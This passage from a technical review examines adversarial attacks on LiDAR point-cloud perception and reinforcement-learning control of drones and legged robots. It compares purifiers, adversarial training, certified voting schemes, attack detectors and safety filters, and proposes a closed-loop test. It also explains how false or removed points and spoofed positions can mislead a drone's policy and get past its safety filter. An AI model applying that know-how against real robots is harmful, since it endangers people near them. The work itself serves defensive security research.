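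On ScanObjectNN, a collection of real scans with noise and missing parts, IF-Defense lowered clean accuracy from 80.4% to 43.3%. A likely reason is that its network had learned to rebuild complete objects, and a real scan, like a drone's view of a tree, doesn't contain enough of the object. The method also takes 3.2 seconds per cloud, during which a drone flying at 3 metres per second covers almost 10 metres.

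A separate benchmark was less favourable to IF-Defense, even on undamaged shapes. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (Ji, Wang and colleagues) tested an attack that slides points along the surface, and measured 43.8% accuracy with IF-Defense and 59.1% with SOR. Jung's team tested the same attack on PointNet and found the reverse order, with 82.0% for IF-Defense and 72.7% for SOR. The ranking of defences evidently depends on the test, and one difference here is that the benchmark's attackers had no access to the victim network.

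Diffusion purification also restores the shape. It adds random noise to the cloud, which swamps a small perturbation, and a trained network then removes the noise step by step. Some of the attack survives if too little noise is added, but the network may rebuild a different object if there is too much.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness for 3D Point Cloud Recognition at Test-Time* (2024) explains that PointDP uses the attacked cloud to guide the rebuilding. This helps preserve the object's identity, but the attacked cloud also contains the perturbation. In *A Critical Revisit of Adversarial Robustness in 3D Point Cloud Recognition*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested PointDP on six network designs with sixteen strong and adaptive attacks, and report robustness 12.6% to 40.3% better than earlier methods. This evidence is stronger than any for DUP-Net because the attackers took the purifier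 into account.

Other diffusion defences have been less consistent. Ada3Diff estimates how distorted a cloud is and sets the amount of noise accordingly. In *PWAVEP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested their own implementation of it and measured PointNet accuracies from 51.1% to 82.2%, depending on the attack. They suspect that Ada3Diff misjudges the severity of subtle attacks.

### Training on attacked clouds

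Adversarial training changes the classifier itself. It looks for network weights θ that minimise the loss under the worst perturbation within a budget:

minimise over θ the average of max L(X + Δ, y; θ)

Here y is the correct label, the maximum is over all permitted perturbations Δ, and the average is over the training objects. In practice, the program attacks the current network, updates the weights so that the network labels the attacked clouds correctly, and repeats. This adds no computing time once the robot is running, but each training step now includes an attack, which took seven gradient steps in the 2020 study.

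That study also found that the result depends heavily on how the network combines its points. The table gives the accuracy of adversarially trained PointNets on ModelNet40. The attack used 200 steps and a budget of 0.05 per coordinate.

| Pooling | Clean objects | Attacked objects |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 80.5% | 16.1% |
| Sum | 76.3% | 25.1% |
| Median | 84.6% | 7.5% |

An ordinary PointNet in the same paper had a clean accuracy of 88.3%, so the model with the usual max pooling lost about 8 percentage points of clean accuracy and still failed on most attacked objects. Median pooling did worst under attack. It might resist a few false points because it ignores a few extreme values, but this attack can move every point.

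DeepSym, an alternative to max pooling, sorts the values of each feature over all the points and passes the sorted list through trained layers, so the result still doesn't depend on the order of the points. DeepSym raised accuracy under attack to 47.0%, 28.5 percentage points above max pooling in the same comparison, without lowering clean accuracy.

In 2023, a team again led by Jiachen Sun questioned this line of defence. They found that adversarial training of point-cloud networks suffers from gradient obfuscation, where the gradients no longer help an attacker find harmful perturbations, even though such perturbations still exist.

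A simple case is a network that rounds every coordinate to the nearest 5 centimetres. A tiny movement usually changes nothing, so the gradient is zero and a gradient-based attack stops. But moving a coordinate from 2.4 to 2.6 centimetres changes the rounded value from 0 to 5. An attacker can find this change by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation or by trying small movements and watching the output. A trained network can have similarly uninformative gradients without explicit rounding. The 47.0% is therefore an upper limit on DeepSym's accuracy within that budget, and a better attack could lower it.

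Adversarial training also tends to protect best against the attack used in training. Jung's team trained PointNet on examples from projected gradient descent and measured 85.8% accuracy under that attack, but only 51.6% under HiT-ADV. The first figure nearly matches the network's clean accuracy of 85.9%, which suggests that the team computed the attack on an ordinary PointNet rather than the retrained one. Sun's team attacked the retrained networks directly and measured much lower accuracy, although the attack budgets may also differ.

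Ji and colleagues proposed hybrid training, which divides the training objects of each class among several attacks that add, move or remove points. In Jung's tests, hybrid training with three attacks raised PointNet's average accuracy from 76.1% to 80.1% but lowered DGCNN's from 77.6% to 76.7%. When Ji's team combined hybrid training with SOR and the surface network from IF-Defense, accuracy averaged 83.45% over a range of attacks. Under their rules, the attacker did not know which defence was in use, so the result is weak evidence of robustness to adaptive attacks.

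### APC and PWAVEP

The two newest purifiers are much more practical than IF-Defense. APC, from Jung's team, is a small network that looks at each point, its neighbours and the overall shape, and outputs a correction to the point's position. Adding the corrections to the attacked cloud gives the purified one. The network learns from pairs of clean and attacked objects, with three terms in its loss:

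- the classifier's ordinary error on the purified cloud
- the Chamfer distance from the purified cloud to the clean one
- the difference between the features that the classifier computes for the two clouds

Training on a variety of attacks helps here too. With the same total amount of data, average accuracy on ModelNet40 rose from 75.5% when training used one attack to 84.7% when it used three. The table compares APC with the other defences on PointNet. The attacked column gives the average over eleven attacks on ModelNet40.

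| Defence | Clean ModelNet40 | Clean ScanObjectNN | Attacked ModelNet40 | Added time per cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 80.4% | 6.0% | None |
| SOR | 86.3% | 79.7% | 65.8% | Not measured |
| DUP-Net | 85.5% | 79.1% | 72.3% | 0.3 s |
| IF-Defense | 84.8% | 43.3% | 80.6% | 3.2 s |
| Adversarial training | 85.9% | 79.3% | 76.1% | None |
| Hybrid training | 86.6% | 79.1% | 80.1% | None |
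| APC | 86.6% | 80.6% | 84.7% | 0.002 s |

APC is fast enough for a LiDAR that delivers ten clouds per second, and it works on real scans. It can also protect a classifier it wasn't trained with, though not always better than the alternatives. When APC was trained with DGCNN and then used to protect PointNet, PointNet's accuracy under attack was 77.2%, compared with 80.6% with IF-Defense.

PWAVEP, a defence from Li's team, needs no training. It relies on the idea that subtle attacks make a surface rough. For three neighbouring points in a row, roughness can be measured by how far each point moves off the surface, adding up the squared differences between neighbours. Moving all three by 1 centimetre gives a roughness of 0, while moving them by 1, −1 and 1 centimetres gives 4 + 4 = 8, although the L2 distance is the same.

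1. PWAVEP connects each point to its 20 nearest neighbours.
2. It uses wavelets, which show both how rapidly the surface varies and where, to separate the fine roughness from the overall shape.
3. It gives each point a score that combines how strongly its roughness affects the classifier with how unusual its distance from its neighbours is.
4. It smooths the points ranked between the top 1% and the top 10%, and deletes the top 1%.

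On ModelNet40, accuracy under five attacks ranged from 66.5% to 89.8% across four networks, while accuracy on clean objects fell by about 1 percentage point. Li and colleagues advertise an improvement from near 0% to 97%, but only the results on ShapeNet, a second set of drawn objects, reach that level. Step 3 also needs the classifier's gradients. When the researchers estimated these from the classifier's outputs instead, accuracy fell by 5.2 points on average and by up to 19 on PointNet++.

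The roughness assumption fits attacks meant to be invisible, because a rough pattern alters the perceived shape less than a smooth one. But an attack on a drone can use a false wall, which is smooth. Ji's benchmark also includes AOF, an attack designed to change the smooth part of the shape, which Li's tests did not include. PWAVEP could also have SOR's problem with wires. It gives higher scores to points with unusual spacing, and the top 1% of a 1,024-point cloud is about ten points, which may be all that a wire contributes.

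In both papers, the main results come from attacks on the classifier alone, so they don't show how well the purifier would withstand an adaptive attack. APC looks especially vulnerable because it is an ordinary network, so an attacker can compute gradients through it. When Sun's team attacked PU-Net and PointNet together this way, accuracy fell to zero.

Results from different papers are also hard to compare. With SOR in front of a PointNet on ModelNet40, accuracy under HiT-ADV was 16.7% in Jung's tests and 59.6% in Li's.

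### Cleaning a LiDAR range image

*Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025) uses data closer to a robot's. Its network takes a range image of a street and labels every pixel as a car, person, tree trunk or other class. The attack changes only the measured distances, each by a limited amount, so every point stays on its own ray.

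Their purifier, DU-AP, looks for a clean image Y that stays close to the received image Yₙ:

minimise ½‖Y − Yₙ‖² + λ·R(Y) + μ·‖∇Y‖²

R is a small trained network that favours realistic range images, ∇Y contains the differences between horizontally adjacent pixels, and λ and μ are weights. DU-AP implements five rounds of this optimisation as the layers of one network.

The researchers measured intersection over union (IoU), averaged over the classes. A class's IoU is the overlap between its predicted and true areas divided by their combined area. These are the results on two public datasets for the middle of three attack strengths.

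| Condition | SemanticKITTI | SemanticPOSS |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.647 | 0.527 |
| Attack, no defence | 0.469 | 0.365 |
| Adversarial training | 0.557 | 0.431 |
| ATOP, a larger purifier | 0.574 | 0.445 |
| DU-AP | 0.593 | 0.460 |

DU-AP recovered about 70% of the lost IoU on SemanticKITTI and 59% on SemanticPOSS. For tree trunks on SemanticPOSS, the attack reduced IoU from 0.300 to 0.124, and DU-AP raised it to 0.251. Adversarial training worked better for cars, with an IoU of 0.671 compared with 0.547 for DU-AP. DU-AP has about 50,000 parameters, while the segmentation network has 4 million and ATOP has 5 million.

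The last term in the formula could distort the distance to thin obstacles. Suppose a wire at 3 metres fills one pixel and the pixels on both sides show a background at 10 metres. With μ = 0.1, the neighbouring pixels fixed and the trained part R left out, the minimum is at 5 metres, so the purified image shows the wire 2 metres farther away than it is. The trained part may correct this, but the street benchmarks give little information about wires.

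Gkillas and colleagues also collected data with a test vehicle on a 20-minute drive and ran DU-AP on its onboard computer. They had no true labels for this drive, so they scored each result against the network's own output on clean data, which makes the clean score 1. The middle attack reduced the score to 0.361, and DU-AP raised it only to 0.437, recovering about 12% of the loss. DU-AP recovered much more on the benchmarks, although the abstract describes its operation on the vehicle as accurate. The recovery on the vehicle may have been smaller partly because neither the sensor nor the streets matched the training data.

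### Certifying a label by voting

All the results so far come from tests against particular attacks, and a better attack could overturn them. Certified robustness is a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget can change the output. For point clouds, the basic method is to classify random subsets of the points and take a vote, as in the PointGuard defence.

1. Draw a small random subset of the points and classify it.
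2. Repeat this many times.
3. Output the label with the most votes.

A modified point can only influence the subsets that contain it. If the cloud has n points, each subset has k, and the attacker modifies t points, the share of subsets with at least one modified point is

q = 1 − C(n − t, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k points from n. With 1,024 points, subsets of 16 and 5 modified points, q is about 7.6%. In the worst case, every affected subset switches its vote from the leading label to the runner-up. The gap then shrinks by twice q, so the leading label must be ahead by more than about 0.15.

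Suppose 60% of the subsets vote "chair" and 40% vote "stool". After the worst possible attack, "chair" still leads by 52.4% to 47.6%, so the label is certified. If the vote started at 55% to 45%, "stool" could win, so the label would not be certified.

Larger subsets include more of the object but are more likely to contain modified points. With subsets of 128 points, the same five points affect 49% of the subsets, and the leading label must be ahead by about 0.98. With subsets of 16, even a unanimous vote isn't enough to certify a label against more than 43 modified points. Modifying every point on a cup that contributes 50 points to a cloud would exceed that limit.

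The amount of computation depends mostly on the number of votes. For methods of this kind, Jung and colleagues put the number at 100 to 10,000 passes through the classifier, plus extra training. At one millisecond per pass, 1,000 votes would take a second, during which a typical LiDAR delivers ten new clouds. PointCert avoids random sampling by using a hash function to assign points to groups, so a moved point can affect only the group it leaves and the group it joins.

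### Certifying against small movements

Voting over random subsets offers no protection if the attacker moves every point slightly, because every subset then contains modified points. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025) presents FreqCert, a certificate designed for this case.

1. It links each point to its nearest neighbours and computes patterns of variation over the resulting graph, from smooth to rough.
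2. It finds the pattern in which each point responds most strongly.
3. It divides the 128 smoothest patterns into 32 overlapping bands and draws 128 points for each band, favouring points whose strongest pattern lies near the band's centre.
4. It classifies the 32 groups separately and takes a vote.

Most points should stay in the same bands when they move slightly. The certified radius is larger when points lie far from band boundaries and neighbouring patterns are clearly separate, and smaller when each point can appear in many groups.

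On ModelNet40, FreqCert certified some objects up to a total L2 displacement of 0.12. Spread evenly over 1,024 points, this is less than 0.004 per point, or about 4 millimetres if the object fits in a ball of radius 1 metre. For comparison, the 2018 attack on PointNet needed an average L2 displacement of 0.30. With smaller groups, FreqCert certified some objects up to about 0.14, but it certified fewer objects at small displacements.

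The standard alternative, randomised smoothing, adds Gaussian noise to the whole cloud many times and takes a vote among the resulting predictions. It certified nothing beyond 0.02, but Zhou and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate, which would scramble an object that fits in a ball of radius 1. Less noise might have given a better result.

The guarantee may also have a gap. The formula for the certified radius depends on the points' bands and on the graph, but has no term for the classifier's sensitivity. A point can move without leaving its band, and that movement alone might change a sensitive classifier's vote. The stated conditions don't appear to rule this out.

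FreqCert also did fairly well against actual attacks with an L2 budget of 1.25, ten times the largest certified radius. With DGCNN, it kept 74.8% accuracy under projected gradient descent and 71.7% under AdvPC, compared with 70.6% and 64.7% for IF-Defense. These test results carry no guarantee.

### What a certificate means for a policy

A certified label is one that no attack within the budget can change for a given point cloud. This is useful to a planner that only needs to know whether an object is a pedestrian. The certificate does not cover the object's estimated position or size, and an attacker may exceed the budget.

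The guarantee is much weaker for a policy that acts on continuous features. In the earlier example of a drone approaching a tree, an attack halved the turning rate while the label stayed correct, so a certificate for the label would have remained valid.

Zhou and colleagues certify only labels, but the counting argument can also limit changes in features that have fixed bounds. If each feature lies between 0 and 1 and the encoder averages it over all the subsets, five modified points can shift the average by at most 0.076. How strongly the policy reacts to such a shift would still be unknown.

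An attacker reaches the certificate's limit on false points sooner when scans are merged. If an attacker adds five false points to each scan and a drone merges five scans, the merged cloud may contain 25 false points. In a cloud of 1,024 points with subsets of 16, these affect about 33% of the subsets, and the leading label must be ahead by 0.66 instead of the 0.15 required for five false points. The certificate also covers only one decision, while a 10-second flight at 50 commands per second involves 500.

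None of these defence experiments tested a robot in a closed loop. Gkillas and colleagues came closest, with a test vehicle, but they scored its segmentation and not its driving. A closed-loop test would also measure the harm a defence can do when there is no attack, such as deleting a wire from the point cloud or delaying a command by 3 seconds.

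## Can the policy be made to withstand false observations?

Training can make a policy much less sensitive to small errors in its observations, and in one study it protected a real walking robot from an attack that had toppled it. But the training experiments below used state vectors or game images, so they didn't test attacks that add or remove points in a cloud. A robot can also look for signs of an attack, or limit its own actions with a separate safety rule. Both defenses work best when they use information the attacker can't alter.

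### Penalising large changes in the action

One approach is to attack the policy while it learns, as adversarial training does with classifiers. Zhang and colleagues tried this on simulated walking robots in 2020, with poor results. An ordinary PPO policy for a humanoid robot achieved a return of 5,271 without an attack. A policy attacked in half of its training steps achieved only 234, probably because it had to learn to walk from unreliable observations.

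Their alternative lets the policy act on clean observations and adds a penalty to the training objective. For each state s that the robot visits, the program runs the action difference attack, which searches B(s), the set of false observations the attacker may present, for the one that changes the average action the most. The program measures that change relative to the action's random variation, then squares and halves it to get the state's penalty. The total penalty is the sum over the visited states. If a drone's turning command averages 10 degrees per second with a standard deviation of 3, and the worst false observation shifts the average to 16, the penalty for that state is ½·(6/3)² = 2. If the average shifts only to 11, the penalty is about 0.06.

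There are two ways to estimate the largest change in the action over the observations in B(s). A gradient search with added noise is simple but may miss the worst observation. A convex relaxation computes an upper bound on the change, so training that lowers the bound is guaranteed to limit the true worst case. The relaxation can also certify a limit on how far the action can move for any observation in B(s).

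On the humanoid, the penalty raised the return under the worst of five attacks from 884 to 6,074. The return without an attack also rose, to 6,624. A version for Atari games penalises changes in the preferred move. In Pong, an attack that changed each pixel by at most 1/255 lowered an ordinary policy's score from 21 to −21, while the policy trained with the penalty still scored 21.

The penalty's theoretical guarantee is much weaker than its performance in these tests. With γ = 0.99, the bound on lost return is informative for the turning drone only if its average command shifts by less than 0.08 degrees per second.

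### Training against a learned adversary

A smooth policy can still make bad decisions when it receives false observations, as the grid-world policy did even though it used no neural network. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the policy and an attacker together.

1. They keep the attacker fixed and use PPO to update the policy on the observations that the attacker has altered.
2. They keep the policy fixed and update the attacker to lower the return.
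3. They repeat both steps until training ends.

They also gave the policy a memory, using a recurrent network called an LSTM, because past observations can help it work out the true state. The table gives the average return without an attack, then the return under the worst of six kinds of attack. The researchers trained 21 policies for each entry and report the one with median robustness.

| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Smoothness penalty | Adversary and memory | All three |
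|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| Ant | 5,687 / −872 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,359 / 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

Combining all three methods gave the best worst-case return on every robot. Memory alone did not help much. On Ant and HalfCheetah, a policy with memory that was trained without an adversary still had a negative return under attack.

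On HalfCheetah, the penalty alone halved the ordinary return. A policy that hardly reacts to changes in its observation is difficult to mislead, but it also reacts less to real changes. On Hopper, a moderate penalty improved both returns, while a very strong one reduced the ordinary return to 1,436.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If an attacker interferes with a share p of HalfCheetah episodes, ordinary PPO scores 7,117 − 7,777p on average and the combined method scores 6,157 − 1,351p, so ordinary PPO does better until attacks affect about 15% of episodes. For a drone, the average may be the wrong measure, because slightly faster flights don't make up for a crash.

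These scores are five or six years old, so they are more useful for understanding the methods than for judging the best current performance. The worst-case scores also reflect only the strongest attacks the researchers found. On Walker2d, the penalised policy earned 3,808 under Robust Sarsa, the strongest attack of 2020, but 2,908 under the learned adversary of 2021.

### Why small balls don't describe false points

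In the walking experiments, B(s) was an L-infinity ball, which limits the change in each normalised entry to ε. This is a reasonable model for a slightly inaccurate joint sensor but a poor one for a point cloud.

On Xu and colleagues' quadrotor, a false point 1 metre away might appear in a sector where the nearest real surface is 9 metres away. One entry of the observation then changes by 8 metres and the other 3,199 stay the same. This false observation lies outside a ball of ε = 5 centimetres around the true observation. Increasing ε to 8 metres includes it, but also includes observations in which every obstacle has moved 8 metres. To keep its action nearly constant over that larger ball, the policy would have to fly almost the same way through a wood as across an open field.

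Raw points are even harder to fit into a ball, since the L-infinity distance is undefined when the attacker adds or removes points.

A more realistic B(s) would let the attacker change a few sectors by any amount. If distances are measured in 10-centimetre steps up to 10 metres, there are 320,000 ways to change one sector and about 51 billion ways to change two. Training could not check them all, but it could use an attack to search for harmful changes.

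The main difficulty, even with a better set, is that a single near point may be a real wire. If B(s) for an empty field includes an observation with one such point, the smoothness penalty trains the policy to ignore wires. No training method can make a policy respond differently to two identical observations, so the policy needs other information to tell them apart, such as earlier scans or a second sensor. Without it, treating every near point as real is usually safer, because an unnecessary detour is better than hitting a wire. This doesn't help when the attacker removes the wire from the cloud.

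### Attacking a walking robot twice

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested adversarial training on ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Their main target was a policy from the winning entry in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition in tunnels and caves. The policy observes the robot's joints and body movements, along with 208 height samples of the surrounding ground.

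The attacker could change the velocity commands by up to 0.5 metres per second and the robot's estimate of its orientation by up to 3 degrees. The orientation errors were realistic, since the robot's estimator was sometimes off by almost 3 degrees on a flat indoor floor. In simulation, the attacker could also push the feet with forces of up to 15 newtons.

1. The researchers trained an attacker with PPO. It lost reward for every step in which the robot stayed up and gained reward when the robot tilted, shook or overloaded its joints.
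2. They ran the attack on the real robot, without the pushes. The robot lost its balance when the orientation error could reach 3 degrees, but not when the limit was 2.
3. They continued training the policy in simulation, replacing the usual random disturbances with the attacker 5% of the time.
4. They trained a new attacker against the improved policy. It failed to topple the robot even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, both in simulation and on the real robot, where an operator also pushed it.

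The extra training had little effect on ordinary walking. On four types of terrain, the average error in following the commanded speed changed by less than 0.01 metres per second.

Within these limits, no single kind of interference made the robot fall, but any two together did. Testing each input separately would have missed this weakness. Random tests can miss weaknesses too. On a simpler policy that can't sense the terrain, none of four standard push tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials, while a learned attacker made the robot fall every time. Only three of 100 volunteers with a background in robotics made the robot fall when they attacked this policy in simulation.

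An attacker trained only to minimise the policy's reward made the robot walk badly rather than fall, because walking badly lowered the reward more. Minimising return is the worst attack by the designer's own measure, but a crash may not score lowest on that measure.

Fine-tuning a policy against one attacker can leave it vulnerable to another. The researchers trained the simpler policy to withstand an attacker that could push only towards one side. A second attacker, free to push towards either side, made the robot fall by pushing the other way. In another experiment, two rounds of attack and training made the robot more resistant on both sides. Each attacker tends to settle on one strategy, so the policy may still have weaknesses even if a second attack fails.

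Nobody altered the 208 height samples, which is the largest gap for a point-cloud policy. Shi and colleagues expect these samples to be vulnerable, but doubt that their method is the best way to choose so many values at once. Their attacker could still read the samples, and in simulation it turned the robot into position at the edge of some stairs before making it fall.

### Drones with false satellite positions

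Two recent studies train drones to avoid other air traffic under GNSS spoofing, in which false satellite signals make the drone miscalculate its position. In both, the policy receives nine numbers instead of a point cloud. They give the relative positions of its goal and an obstacle, and the obstacle's velocity.

*Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) starts with a policy trained against an adversary that controls part of the policy's action, then gradually strengthens a gradient attack on the policy's observations.

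At each stage, they measure the critic's temporal-difference error:

r + γQ(next state, next action) − Q(state, action)

If the critic predicted a return of 10, but the drone receives a reward of 1 and the critic now predicts 8, the error with γ = 0.99 is 1 + 0.99 × 8 − 10 = −1.08. Training adjusts the critic so that the distribution of these errors stays close to their distribution in the previous stage. The distance between two distributions is the average gap between their sorted values, which is 2/3 for errors of (1, 2, 4) and (2, 2, 5). The idea is that different attacks may look different in the observations but disturb the critic in similar ways.

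Under a constant false offset, which was not part of this training, the adapted policy completed 99% to 100% of missions in simulation. The best competing robust policy completed 20% to 24%. An ordinary policy did better than several robust ones, which shows that training against one attack can be useless, or even harmful, against another. One of the methods that failed almost completely shares its name with auto_LiRPA, the software Zhang's team used to compute the bounds for its smoothness penalty.

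A mission counted as successful if the drone reached its goal within 500 steps, so the 99% success rate doesn't measure how often the drone avoided collisions. The learned policy works by adjusting a separate guidance rule that pulls the drone towards the goal and away from obstacles. If the simulator gave this rule the drone's true position, the attack corrupted the input to only part of the controller.

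The team tested a second attack that makes obstacles appear up to 8 metres farther from the drone than they are. Most policies still reached the goal, and the adapted policy needed up to 22% fewer steps than the best robust alternative. The team chose the final version of the adapted policy from three stages of training, taking the one that did best in an evaluation of obstacle avoidance. If that evaluation included the spoofing attacks, they were not entirely new to the method.

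In *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, Panda and Guo (2025) switch between several policies during the flight. Each policy was trained against an adversary with a different amount of control over the action.

1. For each policy, the system measures how far an attack shifts the values predicted by the critic. A smaller shift gives the policy a higher probability of success.
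2. It keeps a running count of successes and failures for each policy, draws a random success rate consistent with each count, and uses the policy with the highest draw.
3. It multiplies the old counts by a factor below 1, so that recent results matter more.

Multiplying by a factor of 0.9 turns a record of 8 successes and 2 failures into 7.2 and 1.8. The estimated success rate is still 80%, but the estimate is less certain, so the system is more likely to try other policies, which helps if the attacker changes tactics. Panda and Guo report shorter paths and more conflict-free flights under gradient attacks and spoofing than with fixed robust policies.

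The method compares the critic's values for true and false observations, but a drone under attack doesn't have the true observations. The claim that the system is "antifragile", meaning that it improves under attack, rests on a proof that a lower bound on the return rises. The return itself could still fall while staying above that bound.

### Detecting an attack in the policy's reasoning

*Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hickling, Aouf and Spencer, 2022) comes closer to a point-cloud attack. The simulated drone carries a LiDAR, and its software projects the points onto a depth image and fills the gaps by interpolation. A policy takes this image and the direction and distance of the goal, and outputs a forward speed and a turning rate.

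The attacker had full access to the policy and changed the depth image for five steps in a row. This reduced the share of completed obstacle courses from 97% to 35%. The attacker could change every pixel, including those filled in by interpolation, which no laser could do. The changes may also have been larger than they look, because the image represents distances up to 100 metres. Changing a pixel by 1/255, which the paper describes as visually undetectable, moves the surface by 39 centimetres.

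The attack strongly changed the drone's turning rate in less than 70% of attempts, even at the best settings. The researchers suggest that the goal's direction, which the attack did not alter, sometimes outweighed the false image.

Both detectors use SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributed to the policy's choice of action. Normally, the edges of obstacles contribute strongly, but under attack the contribution shifts to other pixels.

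| Detector | What it examines | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | SHAP images from 5 steps, with over 300,000 values per step | 80% |
| LSTM | 48 SHAP values from an inner layer, over 10 steps | 91% |

The LSTM detector is also fast enough to run during the flight. When either detector is more than 50% confident of an attack, the drone stops.

A detector with 91% accuracy may still raise many false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 sequences are attacked and the detector is right 91% of the time on both clean and attacked sequences, it catches about nine attacks but also raises about 89 false alarms. If the drone stops at every alarm, roughly ten out of eleven stops are unnecessary. Every stop may also help an attacker who only wants to keep the drone away from a place.

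Hickling and colleagues tested the detectors against an attack aimed only at the policy. An adaptive attack would also try to keep the SHAP values normal. They leave attacks on the detectors to future work.

### Comparing scans and viewpoints

A detector can instead check whether several views of the same scene agree. If one vehicle's point cloud shows a tree where another vehicle's laser pulses passed straight through, one of the two clouds must be wrong. This check needs raw points from both vehicles, overlapping views and accurate relative positions. A 1-degree error in the vehicles' estimated relative heading shifts a trunk 20 metres away by 35 centimetres, which may be enough to cause a false alarm. A cautious fallback is to treat the disputed space as occupied.

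Comparing scans from two vehicles works best against an attack on one vehicle's sensor. A mirror or a shaped object may cause false readings in both vehicles' sensors, and a hostile vehicle could send false scans.

A single robot can compare views by moving. A real tree 5 metres ahead is 4 metres away after the robot advances 1 metre, whereas a false echo with a constant delay still appears at 5 metres. To avoid this inconsistency, the attacker has to know how the robot moves and adjust the delay to match. REIN-EAD (2025) trains a system to choose informative viewpoints as a defence, though for camera-based vision rather than point clouds. Moving to another viewpoint takes time, and a drone flying towards a suspicious gap may have to slow down first.

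### Safety filters

A safety filter checks the policy's command and changes it as little as possible to satisfy a rule. In a simple version, the filter finds the command u that is closest to the policy's command and satisfies

v ≤ k·(d − d_min)

where v is the speed at which the drone approaches the nearest obstacle, d is the distance to it, and d_min is the smallest distance allowed. The constant k determines how early the drone slows down. With k = 1 per second and d_min = 1 metre, a drone 4 metres from a tree may approach at up to 3 metres per second, and a drone 2 metres away at up to 1. If the policy asks for less, the filter does nothing.

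The filter protects against a bad policy but not against a false distance. If the tree is 2 metres away and an attack on the LiDAR makes it appear at 5, the filter allows 4 metres per second instead of 1. If the attack removes the tree from the cloud, the filter does not limit the speed for it. A false point at 1 metre makes the filter stop the drone when no obstacle is there.

A safety rule that receives correct information can still fail if it is too weak. The drone in Hickling's study had a rule that turned it away from nearby obstacles, whose positions came from the simulator. Without an attack, this rule raised the completion rate from 80% to 97%. It apparently stayed on during the attacks, yet most flights failed. The rule only added a turn to the policy's command and never limited the drone's speed, so a sufficiently wrong command could outweigh it.

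A guarantee is possible if the error in the measured distance has a known limit e. The drone must then be able to stop even if the obstacle is e closer than it appears. With a drone of radius R, a reaction delay τ and a braking deceleration a, the measured distance must be at least

R + e + vτ + v²/(2a)

The table gives this distance for a radius of 0.3 metres, a delay of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared.

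| Speed | Error up to 0.1 m | Error up to 0.4 m | Error up to 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 1.1 m | 1.4 m | 4.0 m |
| 3 m/s | 1.8 m | 2.1 m | 4.7 m |
| 4 m/s | 2.8 m | 3.1 m | 5.7 m |

A drone can easily keep a margin for ordinary sensor noise, and it can also manage one for the 0.4-metre error that a false velocity estimate could cause in merged scans. But if an attack can make an obstacle appear 9 metres farther away than it is, the drone needs a measured distance of 10.7 metres to fly at 3 metres per second. The sector format on Xu's quadrotor records distances only up to 10 metres, so the drone could never fly at that speed.

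A second sensor that the same attack doesn't affect, such as a small radar, would allow a smaller margin. If the filter uses the shorter of the two distances, an attacker has to hide the tree from both sensors, although a false obstacle in either one can still stop the drone.

Stopping is safe only if the drone can detect whether it is moving. If it estimates its velocity from the corrupted LiDAR, it may drift instead of hovering in place. The inertial fallback in the D-SLAMSpoof study avoids the false points, but its estimate becomes less accurate over time, so the drone can't hover safely for long.

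## How should a point-cloud control system be tested?

To find out whether an attack on perception endangers a drone, researchers have to let the drone fly on the altered point clouds. Nobody seems to have published such a test for a LiDAR policy trained by reinforcement learning, so the design below is a proposal that draws on experiments with driving software, detectors and other kinds of policy.

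The closest existing test is a driving experiment. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla et al., 2026) tested software that removes the phantom vehicles a roadside mirror can create in a LiDAR's point cloud. Autoware, an open-source driving system, drove a simulated car past the mirror, and in some runs another car followed it.

| Condition | Car stopped for no reason | Following car hit it |
|---|---|---|
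| No mirror, defence on | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| Mirror with its reflection switched off | 0 of 10 | 0 of 4 |
| Attack | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 |
| Attack, defence on | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 |

The runs without a reflection show that the phantom, not the mirror's board, caused the stops. The runs without a mirror test whether the defence disturbs ordinary driving.

In real recordings of such an attack, the detector CenterPoint labelled the phantom as a car in only 13 of 216 scans. This rate can understate the attack's effect on driving, because Autoware's planner stops for any obstacle in the vehicle's path, whatever its label.

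### The threat model and the budget

In a test of Xu and colleagues' quadrotor, for example, the attacker knows all the network weights and alters each scan before the software merges the last five. In the first round, the drone's position and velocity estimates stay correct. In the second, the false points also reach the localisation program. Comparing the two rounds shows how much of the harm comes through each route.

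The budget should be in physical units, with a separate test for each kind of change:

- moving every point by up to 5 centimetres
- adding up to 10 points per scan, none of them within half a metre of the drone
- removing up to 50 points per scan

The attacker also gets a time limit, such as two seconds per flight.

Separate tests for each kind of change matter because robustness to one may not carry over to another. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) found that LiDAR perception models that scored better on clean driving data tended to resist point removal better but were more vulnerable to injected points.

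### One encoder and five conditions

The classifier and the policy should share one encoder. Researchers first train the encoder and policy together with PPO, then freeze the encoder and train a small classifier on its features. The classifier labels the nearest obstacle ahead as a tree, wall, wire or nothing, and the simulator supplies the correct labels. The classifier and policy receive identical features, so differences between attacks on them come from the attacks' objectives.

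| Condition | Change to the point cloud |
|---|---|
| Clean | None |
| Random noise | Random changes that use the full budget |
| Classifier-directed attack | Raises the classifier's loss as much as possible |
| Action-directed attack | Changes the drone's command as much as possible |
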